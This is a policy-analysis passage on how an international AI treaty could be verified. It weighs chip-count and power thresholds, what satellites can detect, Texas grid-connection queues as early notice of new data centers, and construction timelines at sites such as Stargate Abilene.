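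Other states would therefore know for certain about a new site only when chips were about to move there. If the owner installed the first chips two months before the site opened, the notice would arrive about two and a half months before opening. At Huawei's Horinger site, the notice would have arrived more than 17 months into the 20 months of work.

Such late notice does less harm in this treaty than it would in most others, because the technical body could refuse the chip transfer and leave the building empty. If an agreement only required notice, other states could not stop the chips from arriving, and 14 days would be too little time to prepare an inspection.

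Scher and colleagues cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 as a precedent. Under that treaty, states gave each other inventories of their largest warships and agreed to notify each other when they replaced them. Scher and colleagues' draft has an equivalent of the inventory but not of the notice about new construction.

### Why 16

Scher and colleagues worked out how long a cluster just small enough to escape monitoring would need for a forbidden training run. They assumed 8-bit numbers and chips that achieve half of their maximum speed:

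time = total operations / (16 × 1.979 × 10^15 × 0.5)

By this calculation, an undeclared cluster would take 7.3 days to perform 10^22 operations and about two years to perform 10^24. Its owner could therefore carry out a small run without the required approval, but a banned run would take too long to be practical.

Scher and colleagues also considered cost and enforcement. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would own that many. A lower threshold would be harder to enforce, since small clusters are harder to find. They describe their numbers as guesses and think the threshold might have to fall to eight.

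The two-year figure applies to a single cluster working alone. Ten such clusters at different sites could together reach 10^24 operations in 73 days if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency. The memory and bandwidth tests would make this harder, and the treaty would also ban research on training methods that spread the work across many sites.

The protection a chip-count threshold gives also depends on training methods staying the same. Scher and colleagues cite a rate of improvement close to MIRI's 2024 estimate. At that rate, the threshold would have to fall below two H100-equivalents after two years to give the same protection. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* lists progress made before the treaty takes effect among the factors behind the treaty's training limits. Once in effect, the treaty would rely on its ban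 on research into better training methods and more efficient chips, which an agreement that only required notice of data centers would lack.

### Thresholds in operations per second

Other proposals set their thresholds directly in computing speed. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, four of which give numbers. *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) would require a license above 10^17 operations per second and prohibit anything above 10^19.

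Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute proposes higher limits. His proposal in Keep the Future Human's *How to not build AGI* would have companies report the computing behind any model that took more than 10^25 operations to train or runs at more than 10^18 operations per second. At first they would send quarterly estimates. No model could run at more than 10^20 operations per second. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* add that chips in a fast-connected cluster capable of 10^18 operations per second would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep working.

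The table converts these limits with the H100-equivalent and power assumptions used earlier, including a peak PUE of 1.4.

| Proposal and effect | Threshold | H100-equivalents | Facility power with H100s | Facility power with GB300s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, monitoring | 16 H100-equivalents | 16 | 33 kW | 22 kW |
| *A Narrow Path*, license | 10^17 per second | 51 | 103 kW | 68 kW |
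| Aguirre, reporting | 10^18 per second | 505 | 1.0 MW | 0.7 MW |
| *A Narrow Path*, prohibition | 10^19 per second | 5,050 | 10 MW | 7 MW |
| Aguirre, prohibition | 10^20 per second | 50,500 | 103 MW | 68 MW |

All the figures below the first row would double if the proposals meant 16-bit speed. Number formats are easy to confuse. Aguirre, for example, equates 10^18 operations per second with about 1,000 H100s or 100 of NVIDIA's newer B200s, although a B200 is less than three times as fast as an H100 in the same format. The H100 figure matches 16-bit speed, and the B200 figure seems to use a different format or include sparsity.

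Aguirre's highest limit, 10^20 operations per second, also applies to a running model rather than a building. A data center could have far more computing power than that and stay within the limit by dividing its chips among several models. A treaty that adopted the number for data centers would have to specify that it covers the whole site.

### Counting chips or counting buildings

Scher and Thiergart argue that a treaty should track AI chips rather than data centers. A rule requiring states to reveal every data center above 5 MW, for example, would cover hundreds or thousands of sites. Many would contain no AI chips, and some would run a government's classified networks. Inspectors would mostly check for AI chips, so Scher and Thiergart think it might be easier to track the chips from the start. Fewer than 20 factories make the advanced chips that AI requires.

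They also worry that a state could divide a large training run among small sites. Twenty sites with 5,000 H100s each could do the work of one with 100,000, and a government could afford to split the run even if that raised the cost by 30 percent. They estimate that each site would need about 6 MW, as much power as 5,500 American homes use, which is too little to stand out.

Part of their case has weakened since 2024. They cited a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI accounted for less than 20 percent of data center power. According to Epoch AI, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year and efficiency improves by roughly 40 percent a year, which implies that AI's power use grows by about 85 percent a year. Starting from a 20 percent share, two years of growth at that rate would bring AI to about 46 percent if other use stayed flat. This rough estimate is probably too high because other use has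 grown too. Still, if a rule counted buildings, a smaller share of those it covered would now be irrelevant.

The objection also depends heavily on the threshold. A 5 MW threshold would cover many ordinary corporate and government data centers, but few of them are close to 100 MW. Giving notice is also much less demanding for a government than accepting an inspection, although the location of a classified site may itself be secret.

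A chip-count threshold would still subject some sensitive sites to checks. Scher and colleagues expect that some military and intelligence data centers that do no AI work would exceed 16 H100-equivalents. They propose less intrusive checks for these sites, but admit that treating them differently could make the treaty seem unfair.

The main argument for counting power is that builders settle it early. They need a grid connection or their own power plant before the site can run, but they can order chips late and replace them after a few years. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers a site in Nebraska with 237 MW of IT power, 199,000 H100-equivalents and four types of Google chip. Epoch AI expects the site to reach 395 MW and 904,000 H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2028, which would increase its power by two thirds and its computing capacity 4.5-fold. A notice that gave the site's full planned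 power could remain accurate throughout this growth, but one that gave a number of chips would need repeated corrections.

The Omaha figures also show that power alone doesn't measure computing capacity, since each megawatt would support 2.7 times as much computing in 2028 as it does now. Staged notices, like those under modified Code 3.1, could add the chip numbers later. Scher and Thiergart conclude that an international agreement would benefit from monitoring both construction and chips.

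A very low chip threshold would avoid the need for a forecast. Even a 1 MW site has room for about 490 H100s, so anyone planning an AI data center would know that it would exceed a threshold of 16, whatever chips the owner chose. But such a low threshold could require a very large number of notices. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 MW worldwide, compared with 335 to 1,325 above 10 MW, though many of these have no AI chips.

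### What satellites can find

A threshold is easier to enforce if other states can find undeclared sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 MW and might miss smaller ones.

The figure comes mainly from a program for recognizing data centers that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It identified every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four smaller ones (0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW). The sample had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the true limit could be anywhere in that range. The detection rate also doesn't show how many ordinary buildings the program would wrongly flag in a search of a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their limit rests on this single analysis of public information and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

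Cooling equipment is a physical reason to expect a limit of about this size. A 10 MW data center can fit in a building of 2,000 square meters but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building looks unusual. A 1 MW site can use air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels. A 0.1 MW data center fits in a 12-meter container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

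Recognizing a data center in an image is also easier than knowing where to look. When published images don't reveal a site's exact location, Epoch AI searches permits and other text sources for a more precise address. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that some sites are so obscure that no news report, rumor or database mentions them. Epoch AI is a small group using open sources, and its public directory covered 75 sites in August 2026. A government could search much more thoroughly. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that intelligence agencies develop ways to monitor AI computing without other states' cooperation.

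All of this assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a state is trying to, Koopmanschap and Barten think other states cannot rule out a hidden data center of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though the larger size would be difficult to conceal. The state could generate its own power so that no utility recorded an unusual load, or put the data center in a building that already draws a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues suggest that inspectors visit aluminum smelters to check that nobody has converted one into a data center.

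A state might also put the chips under water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether satellites could detect the waste heat. Satellites have tracked warm water up to 100 km from a South Korean nuclear plant, but that plant has a capacity of about 5,900 MW and releases its water at one point on the surface. An underwater data center would release much less heat and spread it at depth. Satellite sensors that accurately measure sea temperature produce coarse images, and a newer commercial satellite with sharp images lacks the infrared bands needed for that measurement. Optical and radar satellites could still detect the site being built and installed, so other states may have their best chance of finding it before it opens.

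Chip records can help with the search, but they are incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. They expect further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have brought 100,000 to 1 million H100s into China. Tracking chips from the factory would work best for future production, but a state could already have enough older chips for a large undeclared cluster.

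### The gap between treaty thresholds and detection

The threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is hundreds of times below the size that satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues chose 16 to make a banned training run impractically slow, while the satellite limit depends on the size of cooling equipment. Their plan for registering existing clusters starts with the largest, which are the most dangerous and the easiest to find.

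| Cluster size in H100-equivalents | Time to 10^24 operations | Deadline for registering it | What a satellite could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | A very large cooling plant |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | A cooling plant too big for the building |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Nothing distinctive |

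A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could complete a banned run in 12 days, and satellites might well miss it. Scher and colleagues would look for clusters of this size using sales records, mandatory reports, interviews, whistleblowers and inspections. Most of these methods need the host state's cooperation, which is least likely if the state itself is hiding the chips.

The draft's "challenge inspections" of suspicious sites have the same weakness. A state would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but only after the treaty's Executive Council had approved the visit by consensus. The council would at first consist of the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of its own territory.

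Negotiators who only want notice of large data centers can set the threshold at a size that other states can detect. Scher and colleagues mention a precedent in the 1963 nuclear test ban, which left out underground explosions because they were hard to detect. A threshold of 100 MW would be ten times the satellite detection limit, so a state that failed to declare a site would run a real risk of discovery.

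The satellite limit is set in megawatts, however, so more computing fits below it as chips improve. Koopmanschap and Barten equate 10 MW with 10,000 H100-equivalents, but with Rubin chips the same power would support 25,000 to 35,000 H100-equivalents.

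## Grid-connection requests in Texas and the problem of speculative projects

Most data centers buy their power from the grid, and a builder usually applies for a connection long before construction starts. This application, called an interconnection request, could serve as a notification trigger because it comes early, has a date and gives a planned capacity in megawatts. Texas offers good evidence on how well that would work because the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs the grid for most of the state, publishes totals for the large connections customers have requested.

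*ERCOT Update* (Vegas 2026), a presentation by ERCOT's chief executive to state legislators, reports 688 such requests as of July 28, 2026, totaling 498 GW. That is almost six times the Texas grid's record demand. In June, the large customers already connected drew just under 4 GW. If every request led to a notice under a treaty, nearly all the notices would describe sites that had not been built, and most of those sites probably never will be.

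### How a customer asks for power

A builder applies to the utility that owns the local power lines. The utility studies whether the grid can carry the new load, and ERCOT reviews the study. ERCOT first set up an interim process because customers wanted to connect large loads on faster schedules, according to its *Large Load Interconnection Process Q&A* (2025). The state's regulator, the Public Utility Commission of Texas, approved a permanent version in May 2025. Both versions also cover customers who build beside a power plant.

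Joining the queue for a grid connection took only an information form, according to ABC13 Houston's *As data centers seek to tap Texas’ energy* (2026). ERCOT sorts requests by utility, project type, capacity and planned start date, so its records include at least those facts. To advance, the builder needs engineering studies and a dynamic model, which simulates how the site's equipment reacts to sudden changes in the grid's voltage.

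None of this describes the chips, and it may not identify the owner. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of the data centers in the queue. *Texas Grid Audit Pauses New Data Center Approvals Across ERCOT* (Bavto, 2026) lists what applicants had to disclose, including who controlled the project, how it would be cooled and whether it would generate its own power.

Builders apply early because the studies and new power lines can take longer than building the data center. In late 2025, when the queue had just passed 200 GW, most projects were aiming to start by the second quarter of 2028, according to Henry's *Large Load Update*. A request then gave about two and a half years' notice, more than the largest sites need to go from empty land to operation. But a request cost so little that a developer could join the queue before looking for money and a tenant.

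### Senate Bill 6

Texas enacted Senate Bill 6 in June 2025 to deal with speculative grid-connection requests. Foley & Lardner's *Public Utility Commission of Texas Issues Proposed Rules for Large Load Interconnections* explains that the law requires the commission to set standards for new or expanded connections where total demand at a single site exceeds 75 MW. One aim is to keep other customers from paying for power lines to sites that never open.

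The law requires the customer to pay a study fee of at least $100,000, show site control (a right to use the land) and provide financial security. The customer must also disclose any similar request elsewhere in Texas whose approval could lead it to change, delay or withdraw this one.

The commission proposed detailed terms in March 2026, and the final amounts may differ. Vegas's *ERCOT Update* (2026) to the Texas Senate in April describes two contracts. The customer would first sign an intermediate agreement, which requires site control, disclosures and security of $50,000 per megawatt, of which 20 percent is refundable. The later interconnection agreement would turn the $50,000 into a nonrefundable fee and require the customer to contribute to the cost of the new lines.

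At $50,000 per megawatt, a 75 MW site would need $3.75 million in security and a 1 GW site $50 million. A developer without a tenant might struggle to find $50 million, but for a company that is sure of its plans it would be a minor expense. At the 2025 price of about $31,000 per H100, the chips for one megawatt cost roughly $15 million, so the security is about a third of one percent of that amount. A large company could therefore keep several alternative sites in the queue for a small part of the cost of building one.

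Utilities have started to apply similar tests. AEP Texas, for example, asks for proof of financial capability, site control, upfront construction funding and a list of overlapping requests, according to Data Center Frontier's *ERCOT Puts Texas AI Megawatts to the Test*.

### Studying requests together in Batch Zero

Until 2026, utilities studied each project separately. If another project affected the same part of the grid, the results became invalid and the utility had to repeat the study. Speculative requests could therefore delay serious ones by years.

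On June 18, 2026, the Public Utility Commission of Texas approved a grouped study called Batch Zero (*PUCT approves new ERCOT process to manage electricity requests from data centers*, 2026). ERCOT now studies all qualifying loads of 75 MW or more together and reserves capacity for each, so a new request no longer invalidates the results.

Builders had until July 10 to supply their studies and dynamic models. Utilities had until July 24 to file each project's disclosures and confirm its financial security, according to lli-radar's unofficial guide, *PGRR145 / NPRR1325 · the batch study process*. On September 3, ERCOT conditionally classified each project as base load, studied load or excluded (Baker Botts, 2026). The batch study takes base loads as given and divides the remaining capacity among the studied loads for each year from 2028 to 2032.

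The results are due on April 9, 2027, although ERCOT's *Batch Zero Verification and Audit PUCT Presentation* (2026) warns that the governor's audit could delay them. According to Utility Dive, ERCOT expects to open applications for the next batch in the summer of 2027 and to publish the final plan for new power lines that fall.

### From 63 GW to 498 GW

The queue grew nearly eightfold in the 19 months after the end of 2024. The 2022 figure below comes from lli-radar's *ERCOT · Large-load interconnection · the public record*, which compiles ERCOT's presentations. The next two figures come from Latitude Media's *ERCOT's large load queue has nearly quadrupled in a single year*, and ERCOT published the rest.

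| Date | Requests in the queue |
|---|---|
| September 2022 | 38 GW |
| End of 2024 | 63 GW |
| November 2025 | 226 GW |
| March 26, 2026 | About 410 GW |
| April 2026 | 446 GW |
| June 2026 | More than 438 GW |
| July 28, 2026 | 498 GW |

Governor Abbott's August 3 letter gave a total of 474 GW, possibly from an earlier count. Nearly 89 percent of the capacity in June was for data centers, some of which mine cryptocurrency instead of running AI.

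RTO Insider's *ERCOT Large Load Interconnection Queue Hits 410 GW* (2026) attributes the queue's jump in March largely to requests submitted by one utility, Oncor. A treaty secretariat that relied on utilities' records could likewise receive hundreds of notices at once for reasons unrelated to the pace of construction.

ERCOT (2026) breaks down the April total by project stage. Requests for 321 GW, or 72 percent, had no studies yet. ERCOT was reviewing another 93.7 GW and had approved the studies for 22 GW. A further 3.2 GW had permission to connect but was not yet running, and ERCOT had observed 5.9 GW in operation.

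The 5.9 GW is the sum of the highest demand each site has ever reached. By a stricter measure, which uses only the highest demand in the latest month, ERCOT (2026) observed 3,966 MW in June, out of 8,926 MW that it had allowed to connect. Some of the difference is capacity that owners have not filled yet, and some may be cryptocurrency miners that switch off when power is expensive.

### How many false alarms each real site would bring

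Suppose a treaty required notice of every connection request. If the share of requests that become working sites is *s*, then:

false alarms per real site = (1 − s) / s

Comparing the load running in June with the queue exaggerates the number of false alarms, because most of the requests were less than a year old and could not have led to a working site yet. The load was 0.9 percent of the queue, which would mean 109 false alarms for each real site. It is fairer to compare today's load with an older queue.

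| Comparison | Share | False alarms per real site |
|---|---|---|
| Load running in June 2026 / queue in June 2026 | 0.9% | 109 |
| Load allowed to connect by June 2026 / queue in June 2026 | 2.0% | 48 |
| Load running in June 2026 / queue at the end of 2024 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Load running in June 2026 / queue in September 2022 | 10% | 9 |
| Load allowed to connect by June 2026 / queue in September 2022 | 23% | 3 |

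The last two rows allow almost four years for construction. They probably overstate the success of the 2022 requests, since some of the load came from later applicants. Newer requests may do worse than the older ones, because the queue has grown much faster than builders can realistically build. Roughly 3 to 15 false alarms per real site is therefore plausible for the older requests, and the number could be higher for the 2026 requests.

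These are shares of capacity, not of the number of projects. The average request in July was for 724 MW. If the sites that open are smaller than that on average, a larger share of requests succeeds than the table shows.

Even at 15 to 1, a secretariat with a permanent staff could read all 688 short forms. The larger danger is that other governments would take the notices at face value. If equipped with GB300 chips, the data centers in the Texas queue would hold about 330 million H100-equivalents, more than 20 times the computing capacity in operation worldwide at the end of 2025. A rival government that believed those numbers might speed up its own construction. Each notice would therefore have to show how far the project had advanced, as ERCOT's categories do.

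### Why one project can appear several times

A company that wants one data center may request grid connections at several sites and build at whichever gets power first. Several developers may also compete for the same tenant, each with its own request. If a tenant wants 500 MW and four developers each apply at two sites, the queue contains eight requests totaling 4 GW, but only one 500 MW site will open.

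The disclosure rule in Senate Bill 6 is aimed at companies that submit several grid-connection requests. It is less useful for competing developers, since each may have only one request and may not know about the others. It also covers only sites in Texas, so a company need not disclose an alternative site in Ohio. An international register could cover all the countries involved if each notice listed the alternative sites and named the intended tenant, but a developer still looking for a tenant could not name one.

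One site can also have more than one status. At Pecos, in west Texas, ERCOT conditionally classified 300 MW of the data center company Core Scientific's load as base load and classified another 300 MW as studied load, according to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Gets Conditional ERCOT Status for 1 GW at Texas Sites*. The first 300 MW is an existing facility. A register that treated each classification as a separate project would count this site twice, so the site would need a permanent identification number.

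### Why a higher threshold would not help much

Raising the threshold is probably not an easy way to remove speculative projects, because the weakest requests in the Texas data tend to be large. The table uses ERCOT's preliminary July 28 sorting of the requests.

| Status for Batch Zero | Requests | Capacity | Average size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible as base load | 150 | 65 GW | 433 MW |
| Eligible, type undecided | 49 | 25 GW | 510 MW |
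| Eligible as studied load | 127 | 114 GW | 898 MW |
| Left out, no dynamic model | 47 | 20 GW | 426 MW |
| Left out, no qualifying study | 315 | 274 GW | 870 MW |

Requesting a gigawatt costs little more than requesting 100 MW. Requests without a qualifying study were on average twice as large as those eligible as base load, the most advanced group, so a 500 MW threshold could miss many real sites and include many speculative ones.

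US federal authorities have used lower thresholds than Texas. In October 2025 the Energy Department proposed rules for loads above 20 MW to the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates transmission between states. FERC's orders of June 2026 used a threshold of 50 MW at a single site. Most of the Texas grid is outside FERC's jurisdiction. The table converts the three thresholds into computing capacity, using the same assumptions as the earlier 100 MW example.

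| Definition of a large load | Threshold | H100-equivalents with GB300 chips | H100-equivalents with Rubin chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy Department proposal, 2025 | 20 MW | 14,800 | 51,000 |
| FERC orders, 2026 | 50 MW | 37,000 | 126,000 |
| Texas Senate Bill 6, 2025 | 75 MW | 55,400 | 190,000 |

Regulators chose these numbers to protect the grid, and none of them depends on what the computers do. All three are below 100 MW, so a treaty with that threshold could use records that American utilities already have to keep, at least where these definitions apply. The records would not cover sites that start without a grid connection, such as xAI's gas-powered ones in Memphis and Southaven, or projects that builders size just below 75 MW.

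### Whether deposits and contracts have removed weak requests

The queue of connection requests more than doubled between November 2025 and July 2026, after Senate Bill 6 became law. This is only weak evidence that deposits fail to deter speculative projects, because most applicants did not have to pay until summer 2026. *ERCOT Large Load* (Haubert, 2026) gives July 15, 2026 as the deadline for Batch Zero applicants to post financial security.

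The July deadlines removed 362 requests, totaling 294 GW, from the 688 under consideration for the study. ERCOT excluded them because they lacked a qualifying study or a dynamic model. The figures show the effect of requiring engineering work, but they don't measure how many builders withdrew because of the deposit. Owners of the excluded requests can try to join a later batch.

About 205 GW remained eligible, still 2.4 times the grid's record demand. By October 2025, ERCOT (2025) had allowed 7,502 MW of large loads to connect, and by June 2026 it had added 1,424 MW. Even at ten times that pace, ERCOT would need almost ten years to connect 205 GW. Many of the eligible projects must therefore fail, shrink or start much later than their owners plan.

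In June, analysts at the energy data company Enverus estimated that 55 projects totaling 21.7 GW would enter Batch Zero, about a tenth of the capacity that ERCOT found eligible in July. The two figures are not directly comparable, because eligibility was only a preliminary step and Enverus studied 197 projects. Still, the gap suggests that outsiders cannot easily tell from public information which requests are serious.

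A signed contract is better evidence of a real project than a connection request, but it is not proof. According to Data Center Frontier, AEP Texas reported 41 GW of contracted new load through 2030 that met the requirements of Senate Bill 6. That load, from one utility's customers, is nearly half the ERCOT grid's record demand. AEP Texas says the timing depends on the availability of resources.

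Under a rule that took effect in March 2026, Texas regulators nevertheless require ERCOT's forecasts after that year to include only the large loads with a signed interconnection agreement that meets the commission's standards. ERCOT had considered keeping all the requests and multiplying them by a "realization rate", the share of earlier projects that had started as planned. Such a rate may work for forecasting total demand, but inspectors need to know which sites to visit.

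The governor's audit shows that officials still doubted the remaining projects. He wrote that any project in violation of state requirements "must be denied connection to the Texas grid", according to Gibson Dunn's *What Governor Abbott’s Data Center Audit Directive Means for ERCOT*. He also complained that some data centers had not complied with the commission's survey of their water and power use. KWBU's *ERCOT to survey more than 400 data centers* (2026) reports that ERCOT planned to question more than 400 data centers, and Walton's *ERCOT aims to complete Texas governor’s data center audit by December* (2026) reports that it planned to finish by December. A foreign government could hardly check the list from outside if a state government with direct authority over these connections needed months to do so. The public record consists mostly of totals, so other countries would depend on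 the United States to pass on the individual entries.

### The lead time lost by waiting for a signature

The table takes a site that joined the queue in November 2025, entered Batch Zero and will start operating on July 1, 2028.

| Event that triggers notice | Date | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Connection request | November 2025 | 32 months |
| Deadline for studies and dynamic model | July 10, 2026 | 24 months |
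| Deadline for confirming financial security | July 24, 2026 | 23 months |
| Conditional classification | September 3, 2026 | 22 months |
| Study results, the earliest likely date for a final agreement | April 9, 2027 | 15 months |
| Final plan for new power lines | Fall 2027 | About 9 months |

Waiting for the final agreement would delay the notice by about 17 months compared with giving it at the time of the request, and construction might already have begun. If construction took 20 months, as at Huawei's Horinger site, work here would start in November 2026, five months before the study results. A cautious builder would wait to learn how much power it would get, but one that had its own generators or was very confident in its application might not.

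An earlier commitment would be a better trigger than the final agreement. By late July 2026, a project in Batch Zero had engineering studies, a dynamic model and money at risk, and the utility had a dated record of all three. Notice at that point would have come nine months after the original request but still almost two years before operation. Other states would also not have received notices about the 362 requests that failed to qualify. The intermediate agreement in the commission's proposal would create a similar record for later projects, as long as builders had to sign it before the grouped study.

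Other countries handle grid connections differently, so a treaty could not copy the Texan steps by name. It could require notice when a builder first signs a utility agreement that puts money at risk for a stated capacity at a named site. A government that owns both the utility and the data center could still delay the signature or keep it secret, so ground-breaking would have to remain the final deadline for notice.

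## From cleared land to first power at Stargate Abilene

If ground-breaking is the final deadline for notice, the lead time depends on how fast companies build. Stargate Abilene, a campus of eight data center buildings in west Texas, is a good site to measure because public records give dates for most of its stages. The energy company Lancium owns the land, Crusoe built the data centers, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at 824 MW of IT power and about 1.02 million H100-equivalents in November 2026.

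The first building was fully running about 16 months after workers began clearing land for it. Lancium had reached a deal with local officials 29 months before clearing began, but the plan then was to mine Bitcoin.

### From Bitcoin to AI

In December 2021, Taylor County and the city of Abilene approved a Lancium campus on about 800 acres. The Development Corporation of Abilene's *Taylor County and City of Abilene Announce Historic Partnership with Lancium for* (2021) describes a site for Bitcoin mining "and other energy-intensive applications". The site would start at 200 MW and could grow past 1 GW. Lancium also received a tax abatement (a temporary cut in local taxes) that month, according to Data Center Dynamics.

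Work then began on a 200 MW substation in May 2022, according to *Abilene Data Center Development* by Mortenson, the contractor. The substation, which Mortenson expanded in 2024, could power the first two AI buildings. Crusoe therefore had a head start over a builder on empty farmland.

Land clearing for those two buildings began on May 31, 2024. Less than three weeks later, the Development Corporation of Abilene (2024) announced changes to Lancium's agreements without mentioning AI or a tenant. The public learned of the new purpose on July 18, when Crusoe (2024) announced a 200 MW AI data center that would expand to 1.2 GW.

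Four days after that, the first building appeared in a register Texas uses to check buildings for disabled access. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) lists "Project Ludicrous Building 1", a one-story data hall of about 480,000 square feet, with no tenant assigned. The entry does not list the building's power or chips.

The tenant and the number of chips changed during construction. In November 2024 local officials expected a "Fortune 100 tenant", according to the Development Corporation of Abilene's *Lancium’s Clean Campus through Crusoe’s 998,000 Square Foot Data Center Project* (2024). Under the original plan, Oracle would lease the site and sublease it to Microsoft for OpenAI's use, according to Raffetto's *Crusoe Begins Second Phase of Abilene Data Center, Adding Six Buildings* (2025). Crusoe first planned for up to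 100,000 chips per building, as Data Center Dynamics reported, and later for up to 50,000.

The planned total of 1.2 GW did not change, so planned power would have stayed accurate for longer in an early notice, as it would have at Google's site in Omaha.

In March 2025, Crusoe (2025) gave "200+ megawatts" for the first two buildings and 1.2 GW for all eight, although eight buildings at 100 MW each would need only 800 MW. The "200+ megawatts" is probably IT power, since Epoch AI estimates that each building has 103 MW of IT power and 147 MW of facility power.

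### How much notice each milestone would have given

The table counts back from September 26, 2025, when Epoch AI estimates that the first building became fully operational.

| Milestone | Date | Months before first operation | Who can observe it | Can the builder delay or relabel it? | Do projects stop afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and tax agreement | December 2021 | 45 | Anyone who follows local government | Yes, by naming another use | Often, judging by builders' pipelines |
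| Work on first substation | May 2022 | 40 | The utility, and anyone with satellite images | Yes, since a substation can serve any large customer | Unknown |
| Land clearing | May 31, 2024 | 16 | Anyone with satellite images | Delay is costly, but relabeling is easy | Sometimes, as in Wisconsin and Wyoming |
| Public announcement | July 18, 2024 | 14 | Anyone | Yes, freely | Often, or they open late |
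| Entry in state register | July 22, 2024 | 14 | Anyone who searches the register | Yes, with code names and late filing | Unknown |
| Permit for on-site gas plant | About August 2024 | 13 | The state regulator | Only by finding other power | Unknown |
| Building frame | September 2024 | 12 | Anyone with satellite images | Delay is costly | Unknown |
| First roof | About December 2024, as planned | 9 | Anyone with satellite images | Delay is costly | Unknown |
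| Grid approval for all 1.2 GW | By March 5, 2025 | At least 7 | The utility and ERCOT | Yes, by applying in phases | Unknown |
| First chips | June 2025 | 3 | The supplier and the buyer | Yes, with small early deliveries | Rarely, since most of the money is then committed |

The date of first operation is uncertain. Crusoe (2025) announced on September 30 that the first phase was running, but also said that Oracle had begun delivering racks in June and that the site had already run some early workloads. If a treaty defined first operation as the moment the first chips run, every lead time in the table could be up to three months shorter.

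Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More Than Its* is the source for the building frame date and the 360 MW gas plant permit, which Texas approved in six days. The grid date comes from Lancium's *765 kV* (2025), a filing in which the company told Texas regulators that the utility and ERCOT had fully approved delivery of 1,200 MW. The approval may have come much earlier than the filing.

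"Ground-breaking" at Abilene could mean early 2022, when Lancium planned to break ground, or June 2024, when Crusoe says construction started. The earlier date is more than three years before any AI chip arrived. A treaty could avoid this ambiguity by setting the deadline at the first earthworks for a data center building, so that roads and substations do not count. It could also cover cryptocurrency mines above the threshold, since some of them become AI sites. Covering mines would have put Abilene on the register in 2021, but it would also have produced many notices about sites that never held an AI chip.

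The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's register would be a poor trigger because builders file at different points. The department registered Crusoe's first building seven weeks after the stated start of construction, Building 3 five weeks before its stated start, and Building 6 almost eight weeks before.

The completion dates in these filings were also unreliable. Building 3 was due in March 2026, but Epoch AI estimates that it began operating in late May. Building 6 was due on December 21, 2026, but Oracle had handed over six of the eight buildings, probably including Building 6, by September 10.

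Other states would have had much more warning of the later phases if the first notice had covered the whole plan. Crusoe's announcement in July 2024 came 14 months before the first building was fully running and about 27 months before the last two were estimated to start running, in November 2026. If each building had needed its own notice when work on it began, other states would have had only 14 or 15 months' warning of Buildings 3 and 6.

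### How Epoch AI dates construction

Epoch AI dates the start of construction to when land clearing or building work becomes visible, or when a local permit confirms it. Low-resolution satellite images arrive roughly every three days, so analysts can date the start fairly exactly if the weather is clear. They then use sharper images, permits and company statements to track the buildings' progress.

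The start of operation is harder to date, because a finished building looks much the same whether or not its chips are running. At Abilene in September 2025, neatly parked cars helped persuade the analysts that Building 1 was complete, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded Building 2. When Epoch AI has no direct evidence, it assumes that operation begins 150 days after the roof is finished. It uses a later date if the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then.

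Individual buildings can differ widely from that average. In an image from February 24, 2025, two buildings at Huawei's Horinger site looked structurally complete, but one still lacked several cooling towers. By Epoch AI's estimates, that building was operating 442 days later, and the other after 107 days. At Abilene, the developer planned in a state filing to begin interior work in a finished shell on December 12, 2024. If the shell was ready on time, full operation followed 288 days later, with the first racks arriving about three months before full operation.

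A treaty that required notice when the first roof goes up could therefore give from three and a half months to more than a year of warning. Requiring notice at land clearing would give more time, and clearing is just as visible from space.

Epoch AI's estimates can be wrong by months even for a well-known site. On April 17, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated that four Abilene buildings were operating. Five days later, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*, a post by Oracle implied that only two were, and the analysts halved their figure. Buildings 3 and 4 had looked complete from above since March. Epoch AI now estimates that they began operating around May 23, but Cleanview, citing a Crusoe press release, reported that they were still offline in June.

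In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) described a database of 13 American sites with about 15 percent of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By September 2026 the database had 86 sites and an estimated 44 percent of global capacity, and by December the estimated share had reached 46 percent. These percentages measure chips already in use, not the share of new building sites that an outside analyst would notice soon after land clearing.

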